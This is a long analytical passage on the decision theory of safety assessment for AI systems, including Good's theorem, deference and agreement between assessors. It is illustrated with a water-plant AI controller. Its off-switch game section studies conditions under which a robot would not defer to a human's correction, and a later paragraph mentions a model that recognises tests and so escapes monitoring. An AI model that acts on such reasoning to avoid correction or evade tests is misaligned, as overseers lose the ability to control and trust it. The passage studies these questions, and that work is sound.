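Statisticians sometimes choose to discard detail, using a rule they can state in full. They do this because every statistical model is slightly wrong, and with enough data even a slight error can dominate the conclusion.

An assessor might run the water plant's controller through 10,000 simulated pressure drops using a model with a small flaw, so that each run overstates the evidence for "safe" over "unsafe" by a factor of 1.01. One such error is harmless, but 10,000 of them multiply to about 10⁴³, enough to overwhelm any reasonable prior.

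Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening*, propose to condition on less. An ordinary analysis treats the observed data as exactly what the model produced. Theirs supposes that the model produced some ideal data, which nobody saw, and that the observed data lie close to them. They measure closeness by *relative entropy*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and they give the permitted distance an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. A larger α therefore means more trust in the model. The result is a *coarsened posterior*, and for n observations it is approximately

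prior × likelihood^(α/(α + n)),

rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The likelihood is the probability of the data under each hypothesis. Raising it to a power below 1 weakens the evidence, as if there were only nα/(α + n) observations. With α = 100 and n = 10,000 the power is about 0.0099, and the data count as about 99 observations. However many more the assessor collects, they will never count as more than 100. His accumulated error shrinks from 10 to the power of 43 to a factor of about 2.7.

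Miller and Dunson tried this on simulated coin tosses, testing whether the coin was fair. They set α to 1,250 to tolerate a shift of about 0.02 in the proportion of heads. When slight corruption of the data made heads come up 51% of the time, the ordinary posterior eventually rejected the fair coin with near certainty, while the coarsened one continued to favour it. When heads came up 56% of the time, both rejected it. In another simulation, the data came from two groups with lopsided distributions, but the model assumed symmetrical bell curves. The ordinary analysis kept adding groups to fit the lopsided shapes as the data grew. With α = 100, the coarsened analysis strongly supported two groups even at 10,000 observations.

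This only appears to breach Good's theorem that free evidence never hurts. The theorem applies when decisions are judged by the reasoner's own probabilities, and the method is meant for people who doubt theirs.

The method protects against errors that are small by the chosen measure of distance, such as slightly wrong curve shapes or a few corrupted records. It protects much less against heavy selection. Suppose the controller really fails 5% of the time, and the developer deletes every failed run before handing over 10,000 clean ones. With α = 100, the assessor treats these as 99 clean runs, which are about 160 times less probable at a 5% failure rate than at zero, so he will still be badly misled. Setting α to 20 would leave the 5% rate credible, but he would have to suspect deletion on that scale beforehand, and Miller and Dunson have no way to infer α from the data. The method also cannot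 supply a missing hypothesis. If none of the assessor's models includes a shared power line, weakening the evidence only makes him less sure which of them to prefer.

The choice of α can greatly change the answer. Miller and Dunson analysed 2,379 births to find out which of 71 measurements helped predict a baby's weight. The ordinary analysis kept about ten of them. With α = 100, usually only the baby's length remained, and with α = 500, the mother's weight did too. An assessor who tries several values and reports the most reassuring one is selecting again, so he should fix α before he sees the results.

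The cap on the evidence is a serious drawback for safety work. A system that fails 1% of the time would still complete 99 runs without a failure about 37% of the time. So with α = 100, no number of failure-free tests can establish a risk as low as the assessor's 0.001. To support that figure, he must either trust his model enough to set α in the thousands or find another kind of evidence.

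## The value of information and the reasons for leaving some out

Miller and Dunson discard part of their evidence because they doubt their model. How much is lost by leaving a fact out depends on the decision someone has to make. Before the operator of the water plant inspected the wiring, she had to decide whether to turn on the AI controller. Suppose a year with the controller running is worth 1 to her town, a serious failure subtracts 100, and leaving the controller off is worth 0. On the assessor's figure of 0.001, deployment is worth 1 − 0.001 × 100 = 0.90, so she deploys.

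She could first find out whether the pumps share a power line. If they do, deployment is worth 1 − 0.04 × 100 = −3, so she leaves the controller off and gets 0. If they don't, deployment is worth about 0.98. Checking first is therefore worth 0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0, or about 0.96. This is 0.06 more than deploying without checking, because she has a 2% chance of avoiding a loss of 3. If a year of the controller is worth £1 million to the town, she should pay up to £60,000 for the inspection before relying on the assurance.

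The inspection has value only because it might change her decision. With these stakes she deploys whenever the risk is below 1%, and a shared line raises it to 4%. If the loss from a failure were 20 instead of 100, deployment would still be worth 0.2 with a shared line, so she would deploy either way and the inspection would be worth nothing to her.

The assurance also limits how much further investigation could be worth. Even if she could foresee every failure, she would deploy at 99.9% of plants and get 0.999 on average, only 0.099 more than she gets without investigating. For someone who would otherwise deploy, further knowledge can add at most 99 times the coarse risk. With an assurance of one in a million, that comes to about £99 for each £1 million of benefit. So a strong enough assurance can justify not investigating further, but not ignoring a shared line she has already found.

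### Good's theorem

Good proved in 1967 that this pattern is general. Let E₁, E₂ and so on be the cells that an observation can tell apart. Write U(a | E) for the *expected utility* of an act a in cell E, meaning the value of its possible outcomes averaged by their probabilities there. A reasoner who doesn't look has to choose one act for all the cells, and its value is

P(E₁) × U(a | E₁) + P(E₂) × U(a | E₂) + …

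If she looks first, she can choose the best act in each cell, which gives

P(E₁) × max U(a | E₁) + P(E₂) × max U(a | E₂) + …

where "max" means the highest value that any available act has in that cell. No act chosen in advance can beat the best act in any cell. Each term in the second sum is therefore at least as large as the matching term in the first, and so is the total. The totals are equal only if a single act is best in every cell that has positive probability, as deployment was when a failure cost 20.

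Others had found versions of this result before Good. Torsell mentions an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, Hosiasson's 1931 paper and a proof in Leonard Savage's 1954 book. Hosiasson also argued that if a bettor's probabilities match the frequencies with which events occur, her actual winnings over many bets will be at least as large with more information as with less. The table of 100,000 plants meets that condition, and inspecting them all raises the total value from 90,000 to 96,000. Individual operators can still lose by inspecting. Of the 2,000 who find a shared line and leave the controller off, 1,920 would have had no failure that year.

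The theorem is about gathering new evidence, whereas Ayer had asked why people should use the evidence they already have. Good answered that existing evidence is like a written record, and that consulting the record is itself an observation. As long as consulting it takes almost no effort, a reasoner should use all of it. Writing everything one knows into a proof takes a great deal of work, so Christiano's reason for leaving knowledge out is compatible with the theorem.

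For an ideal reasoner, then, a deliberately coarse state of knowledge is never better than a finer one she could have without expense or effort. Anyone who prefers the coarse state needs a reason from outside the theorem, such as the expense or effort of learning more, the wish for an argument that covers more cases, or fairness. Schurz's *The requirement of total evidence* discusses an apparent conflict between using all the evidence and political demands not to discriminate on facts such as an applicant's sex. An employer who ignores an applicant's sex may predict slightly less well and accept that for the sake of equal treatment.

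### Better and worse sources

Good compared looking with not looking, while the statistician David Blackwell, in the early 1950s, compared sources of evidence with one another. In his sense, one source is *more informative* than another if someone could imitate the second by adding random noise to the results of the first. Blackwell proved that this holds exactly when every reasoner who maximises expected utility would do at least as well with the first source as with the second, whatever her prior and the stakes. Splitting cells more finely always produces a more informative source, because anyone can ignore the extra distinctions.

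Suppose the operator hires an inspector who reports the wiring correctly 90% of the time. A perfect inspector could imitate him by reversing one report in ten, chosen at random, so the perfect inspector is at least as useful for any decision. Here are the values for the operator's decision.

| Source of information | What the operator does | Average value per plant |
|---|---|---|
| None | Deploys | 0.90 |
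| Inspector right 90% of the time | Deploys whatever he reports | 0.90 |
| Inspector right 90% of the time | Deploys only if he reports separate lines | 0.86 |
| Inspector right 99% of the time | Deploys only if he reports separate lines | 0.95 |
| Inspector always right | Deploys only if he reports separate lines | 0.96 |

The 90% inspector would report a shared line at 11,600 of the 100,000 plants, and he would be wrong about 9,800 of them. The risk at those 11,600 plants averages only 0.6%, so his warning should not stop a careful operator from deploying. His report therefore leaves her no better or worse off.

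Blackwell's ordering leaves many pairs of sources unranked. One inspector might know all about wiring and another all about worn bearings, and neither could reproduce the other's findings. Which one an operator should hire depends on the decision she faces. The same goes for an outside assessor and a developer who each know things the other doesn't.

### Reasoners who misuse what they learn

The proof assumes that the reasoner will weigh each finding correctly and is sure of this beforehand. An operator who treats the 90% inspector's free report as certain ends up with 0.86, when she would have had 0.90 without it. If she knows that she tends to overreact to warnings, she should decline the report.

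*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) generalizes the point. If a reasoner gives any positive probability to updating other than by conditional probability, there is some decision for which she should turn down free information. Few reasoners can rule out updating in another way, because exact updating in a large network of related probabilities is at least as hard as the travelling salesman problem, and a reasoner who knows she is a physical system knows she can malfunction.

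A defender of Good can reply that she is updating wrongly and should correct that, which is good advice for anyone who can follow it. For everyone else, whether to withhold a fact depends on how much it reveals and how badly they would misuse it. Hiding a developer's name from an examiner loses little if the name reveals little about the system. Hiding the shared power line means a loss of 0.06, so the mistakes it prevented would have to cause a larger loss to justify hiding it.

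### Aversion to risk

Expected utility weights outcomes by their probability, but many people care more about the bad ones. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a theory that allows this, called *risk-weighted expected utility*. A reasoner starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. In ordinary expected utility the weight is the probability itself, while a cautious reasoner might use its square.

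Suppose the town is also considering an AI controller for a fountain, where success is worth 1, a breakdown −1 and leaving the controller off 0. Out of 100 similar fountains, the controller would work at 90 and break down at 10. A free test flags ten of the 100, and the controller would work at six of those ten. Without the test, the cautious reasoner values deployment at −1 + 0.9² × 2 = 0.62. If the test flags his fountain, he values deployment at −1 + 0.6² × 2 = −0.28, so he would leave the controller off. With the test, he therefore has a 6% chance of a breakdown, a 10% chance of leaving the controller off and an 84% chance of success. He values this at −1 + 0.94² + 0.84², or about 0.59, which is less than 0.62, so he would rather not have the test. Someone who maximises ordinary expected utility would deploy even at a flagged fountain, and so would be indifferent to having the test.

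The cautious reasoner avoids the test because it might mislead him into giving up a controller that works. According to Neth, Buchak argues that theories of this kind describe many people's preferences better than expected utility does. A defender of Good can answer that the reasoner could take the test and resolve to ignore a flag, which would leave him no worse off. He has reason to avoid the test only if he expects to break that resolution, and many defenders of expected utility count this against the cautious reasoner's theory.

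### When learning widens the uncertainty

Good also assumed that the reasoner has a single probability for every event. Someone who knows very little may prefer to use a set of probability distributions, all of which fit what she knows. Her probabilities are then *imprecise*, and learning can make them even less precise.

Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, recount an example from the statistician Peter Walley. Somebody tosses a coin twice. Each toss taken alone has even odds, but the second may depend on the first in any way. Before you see either toss, the probability that the second is heads is 1/2. Then you see that the first was heads. If the tosses always match, the second is certainly heads, and if they always differ, it is certainly tails. Other connections give every probability in between, so your 1/2 has become the whole interval from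 0 to 1. The same would have happened if the first toss had been tails, so you could have predicted this widening, called *dilation*, before looking.

Operators who learn many facts of unknown relevance are in the same position. With ten even-odds facts, the cell bound for an assurance of 0.001 was above 1, so an operator who refuses to guess how those facts relate to failure must allow any risk from 0 to 1. Suppose she always picks the act with the highest worst-case expected value. Before learning the facts, she deploys the controller, because the risk is 0.001 under every distribution in her set and deployment is worth 0.90. Afterwards, deployment might be worth as little as −99, so she leaves the controller off, whichever of the 1,024 combinations she finds. She would therefore give up almost 0.90 to avoid learning the ten facts, even though they may be irrelevant to her pumps.

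A decision-maker might do better to hear extra facts and ignore them. In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern (2004) imagine a doctor who is deciding between flu and tuberculosis and then learns the patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some neighbourhoods, but the doctor has no idea which. Many doctors would disregard the address and keep to the treatment that is best for the overall rates. The expected result of that treatment is the same however address and disease are related, and Grünwald and Halpern prove that no other policy does better in the worst case.

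In a simple version, an event has probability 1/3 and the reasoner must predict whether it happens. If she ignores an observation whose relevance is unknown, she always predicts that the event won't happen and is wrong a third of the time. If she updates every distribution in her set on it and then minimizes her worst-case chance of error, she tosses a coin and is wrong half the time, whichever distribution is true.

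The proof assumes that the reasoner has no probabilities over the distributions in her set, that the set includes every possible connection between the observation and the event, and that the loss from a mistake does not depend on the observation. In their later paper, Grünwald and Halpern relaxed the second assumption. Ignoring the observation still gives the best worst-case result if, for each overall probability of the event that her set allows, the set includes a distribution with that probability in which the observation is irrelevant to the event. But the operator with a shared power line knows that the line raises the risk to 4%. When the set contains only one distribution, as hers does, the best policy uses all the information.

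Between these extremes, both ignoring an observation and updating on it in the usual way can be wrong. Grünwald and Halpern show this with the Monty Hall game, adding a small cost for switching doors. A contestant who picks door 1 and ignores the host's choice stays with her door to save the cost. One who updates every distribution and then guards against the worst switches slightly less than half the time. But the best plan made in advance is always to switch, which wins the car two times in three whatever the host's habits. A contestant who assumes the worst after each door is guarding against both a host who opens door 2 whenever he can and a host who opens door 3 whenever he can, though the host can't have both habits at once.

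A reasoner can avoid dilation by putting a prior over the possible connections, but a convenient prior may still mislead her. Grünwald and Halpern calculated what happens when an observation is irrelevant to a fair coin toss and one kind of wrong prediction is penalized 1.4 times as heavily as the other. A reasoner who started from a uniform prior and had seen four earlier cases had an average loss about 14% higher than one who ignored the observation, because the four cases often suggested a connection that wasn't there. Grünwald and Halpern noted that a prior that gave substantial weight to irrelevance would do better. If the observation had instead predicted the toss perfectly, the reasoner with the uniform prior would have been right, while the one who ignored the observation would have been wrong half the time.

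The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld instead concluded from dilation that a rule is to some extent flawed if it makes people pay to avoid free information. Grünwald and Halpern agree that assuming the worst after each observation is a poor policy, but they think choosing a worst-case plan in advance or ignoring the observation is reasonable. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that Good's theorem does not hold for imprecise probabilities under the plausible existing decision theories, and that much depends on how a reasoner should approach a series of decisions.

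Neth cites *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008), by Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Seidenfeld, for the point that people with imprecise probabilities do not always value learning. He cites earlier work by the same three for an exception that arises even with precise probabilities. Some theories allow a lottery in which every positive whole number is equally likely, so that each has probability zero. Two players who each draw a number may begin with even odds of holding the higher one. But whatever number a player sees on her own ticket, only finitely many are lower, so she would rather not look, because looking would make her certain that the other player has beaten her. Defenders of Good can exclude such lotteries, and the problem cannot arise with a finite number of cells, because the law of total probability then always holds.

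### Evidence that an adversary can use

A worst-case reasoner treats the world as an opponent, so it matters what the opponent knows. Grünwald and Halpern compare two games against a bookie who picks a distribution from the reasoner's set. In the first, he picks before the observation, and her best reply is the plan she would have made in advance. In the second, he picks after seeing the observation, so she should update every distribution and guard against the worst. She may then be worse off than if neither had seen anything, because the observation can help the bookie more than it helps her.

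A related problem arises when the stakes depend on the observation. An operator who doesn't know what the version number of the controller's software means can safely ignore it only if nobody else is using it against her. If a supplier does know what it means and sells only the dangerous versions, her 0.90 is an average that includes plants to which he never offers the controller.

Defenders of Good reply that when an adversary has chosen or written the evidence, a reasoner who knows his habits should condition on his decision to show it to her, as with the developer who published only some test results. The evidence then cannot lower her expected utility. If she has no good model of his habits, she may do better to ignore him. Sometimes listening itself changes what he does. For example, an extortionist has no reason to threaten an operator who is known never to open anonymous letters. In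 such cases, listening is not free in Good's sense, because it makes a threat more likely.

### The off-switch game

Some AI researchers have used the value of information to argue that an AI system would let people switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a robot that tries to satisfy a human's preferences but is unsure what they are. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human approve or reject it.

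Neth discusses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which a robot, Rob, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob can tell, the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking outright has an expected value of 10. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. If she rejects it, the value is 0, so asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 30 = 18. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human approves exactly the actions that don't harm her interests, deferring to her is never worse than acting, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could either help or harm her. They compared their reasoning to the theorem on the value of information.

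The argument therefore needs Good's assumptions that the robot maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update by conditional probability. Neth argues that designers may have reasons to build systems with imprecise probabilities or some aversion to risk, and that an advanced system would probably allow for errors in its own updating. Any of these could give the robot a reason to avoid learning what Alice wants. A referee of his paper suggested that designers could avoid building such systems. Neth accepts that this is reasonable but thinks it would have a drawback, since many people are averse to risk and might want an AI system to share that aversion.

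He also shows that deference can fail even when all of Good's assumptions hold. Suppose the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90, so booking outright is worth 40. If Alice always answers correctly, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If Rob gets the wrong answer with probability e, perhaps because he misheard Alice or because she is deceiving herself, the value of asking falls to 40.5 − 41e, which is less than 40 once e exceeds about 1.2%.

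Good's theorem still holds here, because a robot that defers does more than learn Alice's answer. It has to do what she says, so it can't hear her answer and book anyway. The operator who had to obey the 90% inspector was in the same position, and her value fell from 0.90 to 0.86. If Rob could listen and then decide for itself, listening would never lower its expected utility, but with an error rate of 2% it would book the hotel whatever Alice said.

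Neth agrees that if Rob's prior is reasonable, it seems acceptable for Rob not to defer when it has good reason to think Alice's answer is mistaken. But the model was meant to make a robot defer even if its designers had failed to specify human preferences correctly. If people sometimes give misleading answers, whether the robot defers depends on its prior over those preferences, which would presumably be just as hard for the designers to specify.

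## When another reasoner's verdict is evidence for us

In the off-switch game, the robot had to decide how far to trust a human who knew her own preferences better than it did. The operator of the water plant has the opposite problem, because she knows everything the assessor knows, plus one more fact. In *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004), the philosopher Ned Hall distinguished two reasons for deferring to someone. A *database expert* has facts that we lack, while an *analyst expert* is better than we are at working out what facts imply. A weather forecaster is usually both, since she has satellite data and knows how to interpret them.

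When an assessor has fewer facts than the operator, his verdict can be evidence for her only if he has analyzed his facts better than she has, for instance by running simulations of the controller that she hasn't run.

### Deferring to a conditional probability

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, describes how to defer to someone who lacks a fact you know. Suppose your forecaster puts the chance of rain at 5%, but she doesn't know that you have been seeding the clouds. To use her skill without ignoring the seeding, you should replace her 5% with the probability she would have if she knew about it.

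The general rule follows from two assumptions. You trust the way the adviser gets from facts to probabilities, so you want the probability he would reach with all your facts. He also takes in new facts by conditional probability. Write P′ for his probabilities, H for the hypothesis and X for the facts that you have and he lacks. Telling him X would move him from P′(H) to P′(H | X), so

your probability of H = P′(H | X).

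The assessor published a risk of serious failure of 0.001, but his own figures give a risk of 0.04 if the line is shared. An operator who knows the line is shared and trusts the assessor's judgment completely therefore adopts 0.04.

If she had found the shared line without knowing how dangerous it was, the 0.04 would be new information to her, and she couldn't have worked it out from the 0.001. She should ask him what risk he would assign to a plant whose pumps share a line. An OpenAI engineer who reads METR's conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol could ask METR a similar question. Asking hypothetically doesn't confirm that the condition holds, although it may strongly hint that it does.

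The rule also covers knowledge that someone sets aside on purpose. Elga discusses Joe, who remembers eating sushi this morning and expects to have forgotten it in a year. His future doubt gives him no reason to doubt now, because his future self would be confident again if he had Joe's present memories. Similarly, a chemist who imagines what she would think of an AI system if she knew little chemistry should ask what that self would conclude if she also had the chemical knowledge. Often there is no answer, because a self who lacks the concepts in X has no P′(H | X) for the chemist to adopt.

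Even where the rule applies, Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable. If the forecaster became confident that it would rain eggplants, you would conclude that she was crazy. You also cannot be certain of your ability to pick good advisers.

### When the verdict adds nothing

Suppose the operator has the assessor's whole file and has reasoned from it correctly. Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, illustrates her situation with a detective who looks for a suspect's fingerprints because they would show that the suspect was at the scene. Once she knows by other means that the suspect was there when the crime took place, the fingerprints tell her nothing more about guilt. The suspect's presence *screens off* the fingerprints. In the same way, the file screens off the verdict:

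P(safe | file and verdict) = P(safe | file).

The assessor had only the file to go on. Given its contents, he was as likely to reach his verdict if the plant was unsafe as if it was safe, so the likelihood ratio of the verdict is 1.

But people make mistakes, and they can't always tell when. Weatherson discusses the philosopher David Christensen's case of someone who solves a simple logic puzzle and then hears that she has taken a drug that impairs most people's logic. Christensen holds that she now has evidence against her answer. Yet she still has the facts of the puzzle, which entail her answer. Weatherson argues that Christensen's view works only if her judgment about the facts replaces the facts as her evidence, a principle he calls "judgments screen evidence".

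The principle matters when the operator and the assessor trace the same wiring diagram and disagree about whether two lines meet. On Elga's view, the operator should be as confident that she is right as she would have been before either of them looked, on the supposition that they would disagree. If she regarded the assessor as equally reliable, that probability is 1/2. Elga argues that if she could give her own reading more weight than this, she could come to think herself the better reader just by treating each disagreement as more likely the assessor's mistake. Weatherson replies that if she has read the diagram properly and can see where the assessor went wrong, she has excellent evidence that the mistake is his. Weatherson rejects the principle that judgments screen evidence, and with it Elga's view. He adds that Elga's view needs some restriction, since two engineers who make the same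 irrational inference should not be able to justify it by agreeing.

Weatherson's reply seems right for a wiring diagram, because they can trace the lines again together. It is less convincing when nobody can recheck each step, as with a long chain of judgments about how a large AI model will behave. Her confidence in her own reading then depends largely on how often such readings turn out right, and the assessor may have just as good a record.

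### What a report of "safe" is worth

An operator who has not done the assessor's work can treat his verdict like an instrument reading. Suppose 10% of systems contain a hazard. The first assessor misses 10% of hazards and clears 95% of safe systems, so his "safe" verdict has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.10, or 9.5. The second knows nothing about the hazards' domain and clears 95% of systems whether or not they contain a hazard. The third is an electrical engineer assessing systems where half the hazards are electrical and half are chemical. She matches the first assessor on electrical hazards and the second on chemical ones. The table shows the results when each assessor examines 10,000 systems.

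| Assessor | Cleared, out of 1,000 hazardous systems | Cleared, out of 9,000 safe systems | Chance of a hazard after "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the domain | 100 | 8,550 | 1.2% |
| Lacks the domain | 950 | 8,550 | 10% |
| Knows only the electrical half | 525 | 8,550 | 5.8% |

The second assessor's verdict of "safe" gives the operator no evidence that the system is safe, because he clears hazardous systems as often as safe ones. He may still be careful and honest, and he clears 95% of safe systems, the same rate as the first assessor.

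The electrical engineer's assurance nearly halves the overall risk, but it does not lower the risk of chemical hazards. Of the 9,075 systems she clears, 475 contain a chemical hazard, which is 5.2%, slightly more than the 5% before she looked. Further electrical tests can never bring the overall risk below about 5.3%. A chemist who reads her report should therefore worry less about the wiring but no less about the chemicals.

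The same arithmetic shows when a second reader of a file is useful. Suppose the operator reads the file herself, is as accurate as the assessor, and concludes "safe", which brings the risk to 1.2%. If the assessor also says "safe" and his mistakes are independent of hers, the risk falls to about 0.12%. If they would always make the same mistakes, it stays at 1.2%. Reading the file completely screens off his verdict only if she is certain she has made no mistake.

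The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo similarly argues that passing a test supports a claim only if the test was *severe*, meaning that the claim would very probably have failed it if it were false. The first assessor would have flagged 90% of hazardous systems, and the second only 5%. Mayo doesn't assign probabilities to hypotheses, so she would not calculate the 1.2%, but she would agree that the second assessor has given the operator no evidence of safety.

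A high alarm rate isn't enough to make a "safe" verdict informative either. An assessor who rejects 90% of all systems, safe or not, catches 90% of hazards, but his "safe" verdicts have a likelihood ratio of 1, so they are no evidence of safety. Mayo separately requires that the result fit the claim, and a verdict that is as probable when the claim is false as when it is true fits it poorly. To measure how often the assessor rejects safe and unsafe systems, a regulator could give him some systems known to be sound and others with planted hazards. But someone has to know the domain well enough to plant the hazards, and in several real cases the testers did not know the hazard existed.

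### Agreement without shared facts

An assessor and a developer can agree even when something important is missing. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two people with the same prior must have the same posterior if their posteriors are *common knowledge*, meaning that each knows both posteriors, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

Liang gives a short proof. Common knowledge determines a set of possibilities that can be divided exactly into the first person's cells, and also into the second person's. The probability of the hypothesis within this set is the average of the first person's probabilities across his cells. Since he assigns q₁ in each of them, that average is q₁. The same reasoning with the second person's cells gives q₂, so q₁ = q₂.

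People can reach agreement by announcing their probabilities in turn, and even a repeated figure can be informative. In one of Liang's examples, there are nine equally likely possibilities, numbered 1 to 9, and Bob and Carly want to know whether the truth is 3 or 4. It is actually 1. Bob knows only that it is 1, 2 or 3, and says 1/3. Carly knows only that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and says 1/2. For all Carly knows, Bob's information could instead be that the truth is 4, 5 or 6, and he would still have said 1/3. But in that case he would have inferred from her 1/2 that the truth was 4, and announced a probability of 1. When he repeats 1/3, she rules that case out and changes her own probability to 1/3.

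In the water plant example, the assessor and the operator agree after one exchange. The assessor says 0.001, which the operator could have predicted. The operator says 0.04, and the assessor infers that the line is shared and moves to 0.04. Aumann's theorem therefore gives the operator no reason to move towards the assessor's original figure.

When each side has a fact that the other lacks, they can agree too early. In the other town, where the builders connected each pump at random to line A or line B, suppose the operator knows only that the main pump is on line A, and the assessor knows only that the backup is on line A. Each puts the probability of a shared line at 1/2. When they announce this, neither learns anything, and they agree completely by Aumann's standard. If they had told each other what they knew, both would have been certain that the pumps were both on line A. The economists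 John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that announcements lead to agreement, but that the agreed figure need not be the one people would reach by pooling their facts.

In *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) look for conditions under which exchanging predictions is as good as pooling facts. Their main condition is that whenever a formula using both parties' facts can beat a constant guess, at least one party can also beat that guess using only its own facts. The two power lines violate this condition because neither fact is useful without the other. They also prove that, for any shared prior, two ideal reasoners who reach agreement are at least as accurate as the best linear formula based on their combined facts. In the town with random wiring, the best linear formula is to answer 1/2 every time, so the result guarantees only that the reasoners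 do at least as well as that constant guess.

Agreement that a risk is low can mislead in the same way. An assessor may know that a model has learned to recognise tests, while the developer knows that its own monitoring relies on those tests. If neither fact is alarming alone, both parties could truthfully report a low risk, and they would have to share the facts behind their estimates to discover the danger.

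### Letting someone else decide

The assessor's probabilities can be worth acting on even when the operator shouldn't adopt them as their own. Suppose there are 400 controllers, half of them safe, and the operator can't tell which. The assessor correctly identifies 100 safe controllers and 100 unsafe ones with certainty. He gives each of the other 200 a 60% chance of being safe, although only half of them are. Deploying a safe controller is worth 9, deploying an unsafe one is worth −11, and leaving a controller off is worth 0.

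On her own, the operator values deployment at −1, so she leaves every controller off. If she lets the assessor decide, he deploys the 300 controllers that he rates at 60% or more. Of these, 200 are safe, so the average value across all 400 controllers is (200 × 9 − 100 × 11)/400 = 1.75. She therefore does better by letting him decide, even though he is overconfident about half the controllers. She could raise the average to 2.25 by hearing his figure, allowing for his overconfidence, and deploying only the 100 he is certain about.

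The pattern of probabilities comes from Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, who propose that deferring to someone means preferring to let them decide. They show that this preference, applied to every possible decision, is equivalent to a condition on estimates that they call *total trust*. For any quantity and any threshold t,

your estimate, given that the adviser's estimate is at least t, is at least t.

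The 300 controllers that the assessor rates at 60% or more meet this condition, since 67% of them are safe. The operator doesn't have to believe that exactly 60% of the controllers rated at 60% are safe.

The two ideas are equivalent because any failure of trust can lead to a bad decision. If the operator thought that deployments the assessor valued at 1 or more were worth only 0.5 on average, she would not want him choosing between deployment and a sure 0.9. He would deploy in exactly those cases, and she would expect to lose 0.4 each time. Dorst and colleagues also prove that total trust is equivalent to expecting the adviser's estimates to be more accurate than one's own on every measure in a wide class of reasonable accuracy measures.

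Older theories of deference have trouble with advisers who are unsure whether their own opinions deserve deference. The principle of *Reflection* requires people to copy the expert's probabilities exactly. Suppose you know that an expert gives safety a probability of 0.9 when the system is safe and 0.2 when it isn't. If he says 0.9, you should be certain the system is safe, so copying him would be a mistake. A revised principle, which adopts the probabilities he would have if he learned which opinions were the expert's, handles this case. But it also permits deference to someone who gives safety 0.2 when the system is safe and 0.8 when it isn't. Anyone who learned his figure could infer the truth, yet he would lose every even-odds bet he made on safety. Total trust permits deference to the first expert but not the second.

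Good's theorem that free evidence never hurts an ideal reasoner is closely related. If the "adviser" is the operator herself after a free inspection, preferring to let her later self decide is the same as valuing the inspection. But once she has found the shared line, she can't totally trust an assessor who doesn't know about it. If a failure is worth −100, he would still turn on the controller at a plant where she knows deployment is worth −3.

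We can also trust another reasoner on just one question. The operator of the 400 controllers can let the assessor make any decision whose outcome depends only on whether a randomly drawn controller is safe. She should not let him make one whose gains and losses come only from the controllers he rates at 60%, because the odds that those are safe are even, and a gain of 9 then doesn't make up for a loss of 11.

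### Readers with different priors

An assessor's posterior combines his evidence with a prior that his readers may not share. If the first assessor reports only his final estimate of 1.2%, an operator who began with a 30% chance of a hazard can't tell how much to lower her own estimate. If he also publishes how often he misses hazards and how often he clears safe systems, she can divide her prior odds by the likelihood ratio of 9.5, which lowers her estimate to 4.3%.

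People who disagree often expect further testing to settle the matter in their favour. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020), in *Information Validates the Prior*, prove that consistent reasoners should expect this. Under conditions that always hold for a yes-or-no question, each person expects better information to bring the other's belief, on average, closer to their own prior. In the earlier example of different priors, the operator thought 30% of plants had shared lines and the assessor thought 2% did. The table shows what each expects the other to believe after an inspection.

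| Inspector | Assessor's probability, as the operator expects it | Operator's probability, as the assessor expects it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 30% |
| Right 90% of the time | 5.4% | 13% |
| Right 99% of the time | 20% | 3.3% |
| Always right | 30% | 2% |

Both therefore expect a better inspection to shrink their disagreement, though a particular result can widen it. If the 90% inspector reports a shared line, the operator moves to 79% and the assessor to only 16%, so the gap grows from 28 percentage points to about 64. A developer's confidence that further tests will persuade a sceptic is not evidence of safety, because a sceptic who reasons just as well is equally confident that the tests will persuade the developer.

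Kartik and colleagues also apply the result to voluntary testing, in a model where people share a prior but a seller knows more than the market about its product's quality. Taking a test costs money, and buyers think better of sellers who take it. The sellers who are only just willing to be tested have the worst products among those who volunteer, and they benefit when buyers mistake them for better ones. A more informative test is more likely to expose them, so fewer sellers volunteer. If a regulator relies on volunteers, a more demanding assessor may therefore attract fewer developers.

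## Abstractions that can only overstate danger

However demanding the assessor, the verdicts considered so far show only that safety is more or less probable, and one more fact can overturn them. A deductive proof doesn't have this weakness. But nobody can write down everything that a water plant or a neural network might do, so the proof has to be about a simplified model, chosen so that it can err only by overstating the danger.

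A *sound over-approximation* is a simplified model that includes every behaviour of the real system, and perhaps more. Patrick and Radhia Cousot built a general theory of such models for computer programs in 1977 and called it *abstract interpretation*. Cousot explains in *Abstract Interpretation Based Formal Methods and Future Challenges* that some approximation is unavoidable because no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is correct. Cousot (2000) outlines the method, which defines all the executions of a program mathematically and then checks the specification on an approximation of them. The first specifications were simple, such as the absence of run-time errors.

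Suppose the assessor of the water plant wants to show that its pipes will not burst. The pipes can withstand 10 bar, and the pumps cannot push the pressure above 8. He doesn't know how the pumps are wired, so his model lets either pump start or stop at any moment and lets the pressure take any value from 0 to 8 bar. Many of these behaviours will never occur at the real plant. But none of them bursts a pipe, so if the model includes everything the plant can do, the plant's pipes won't burst either.

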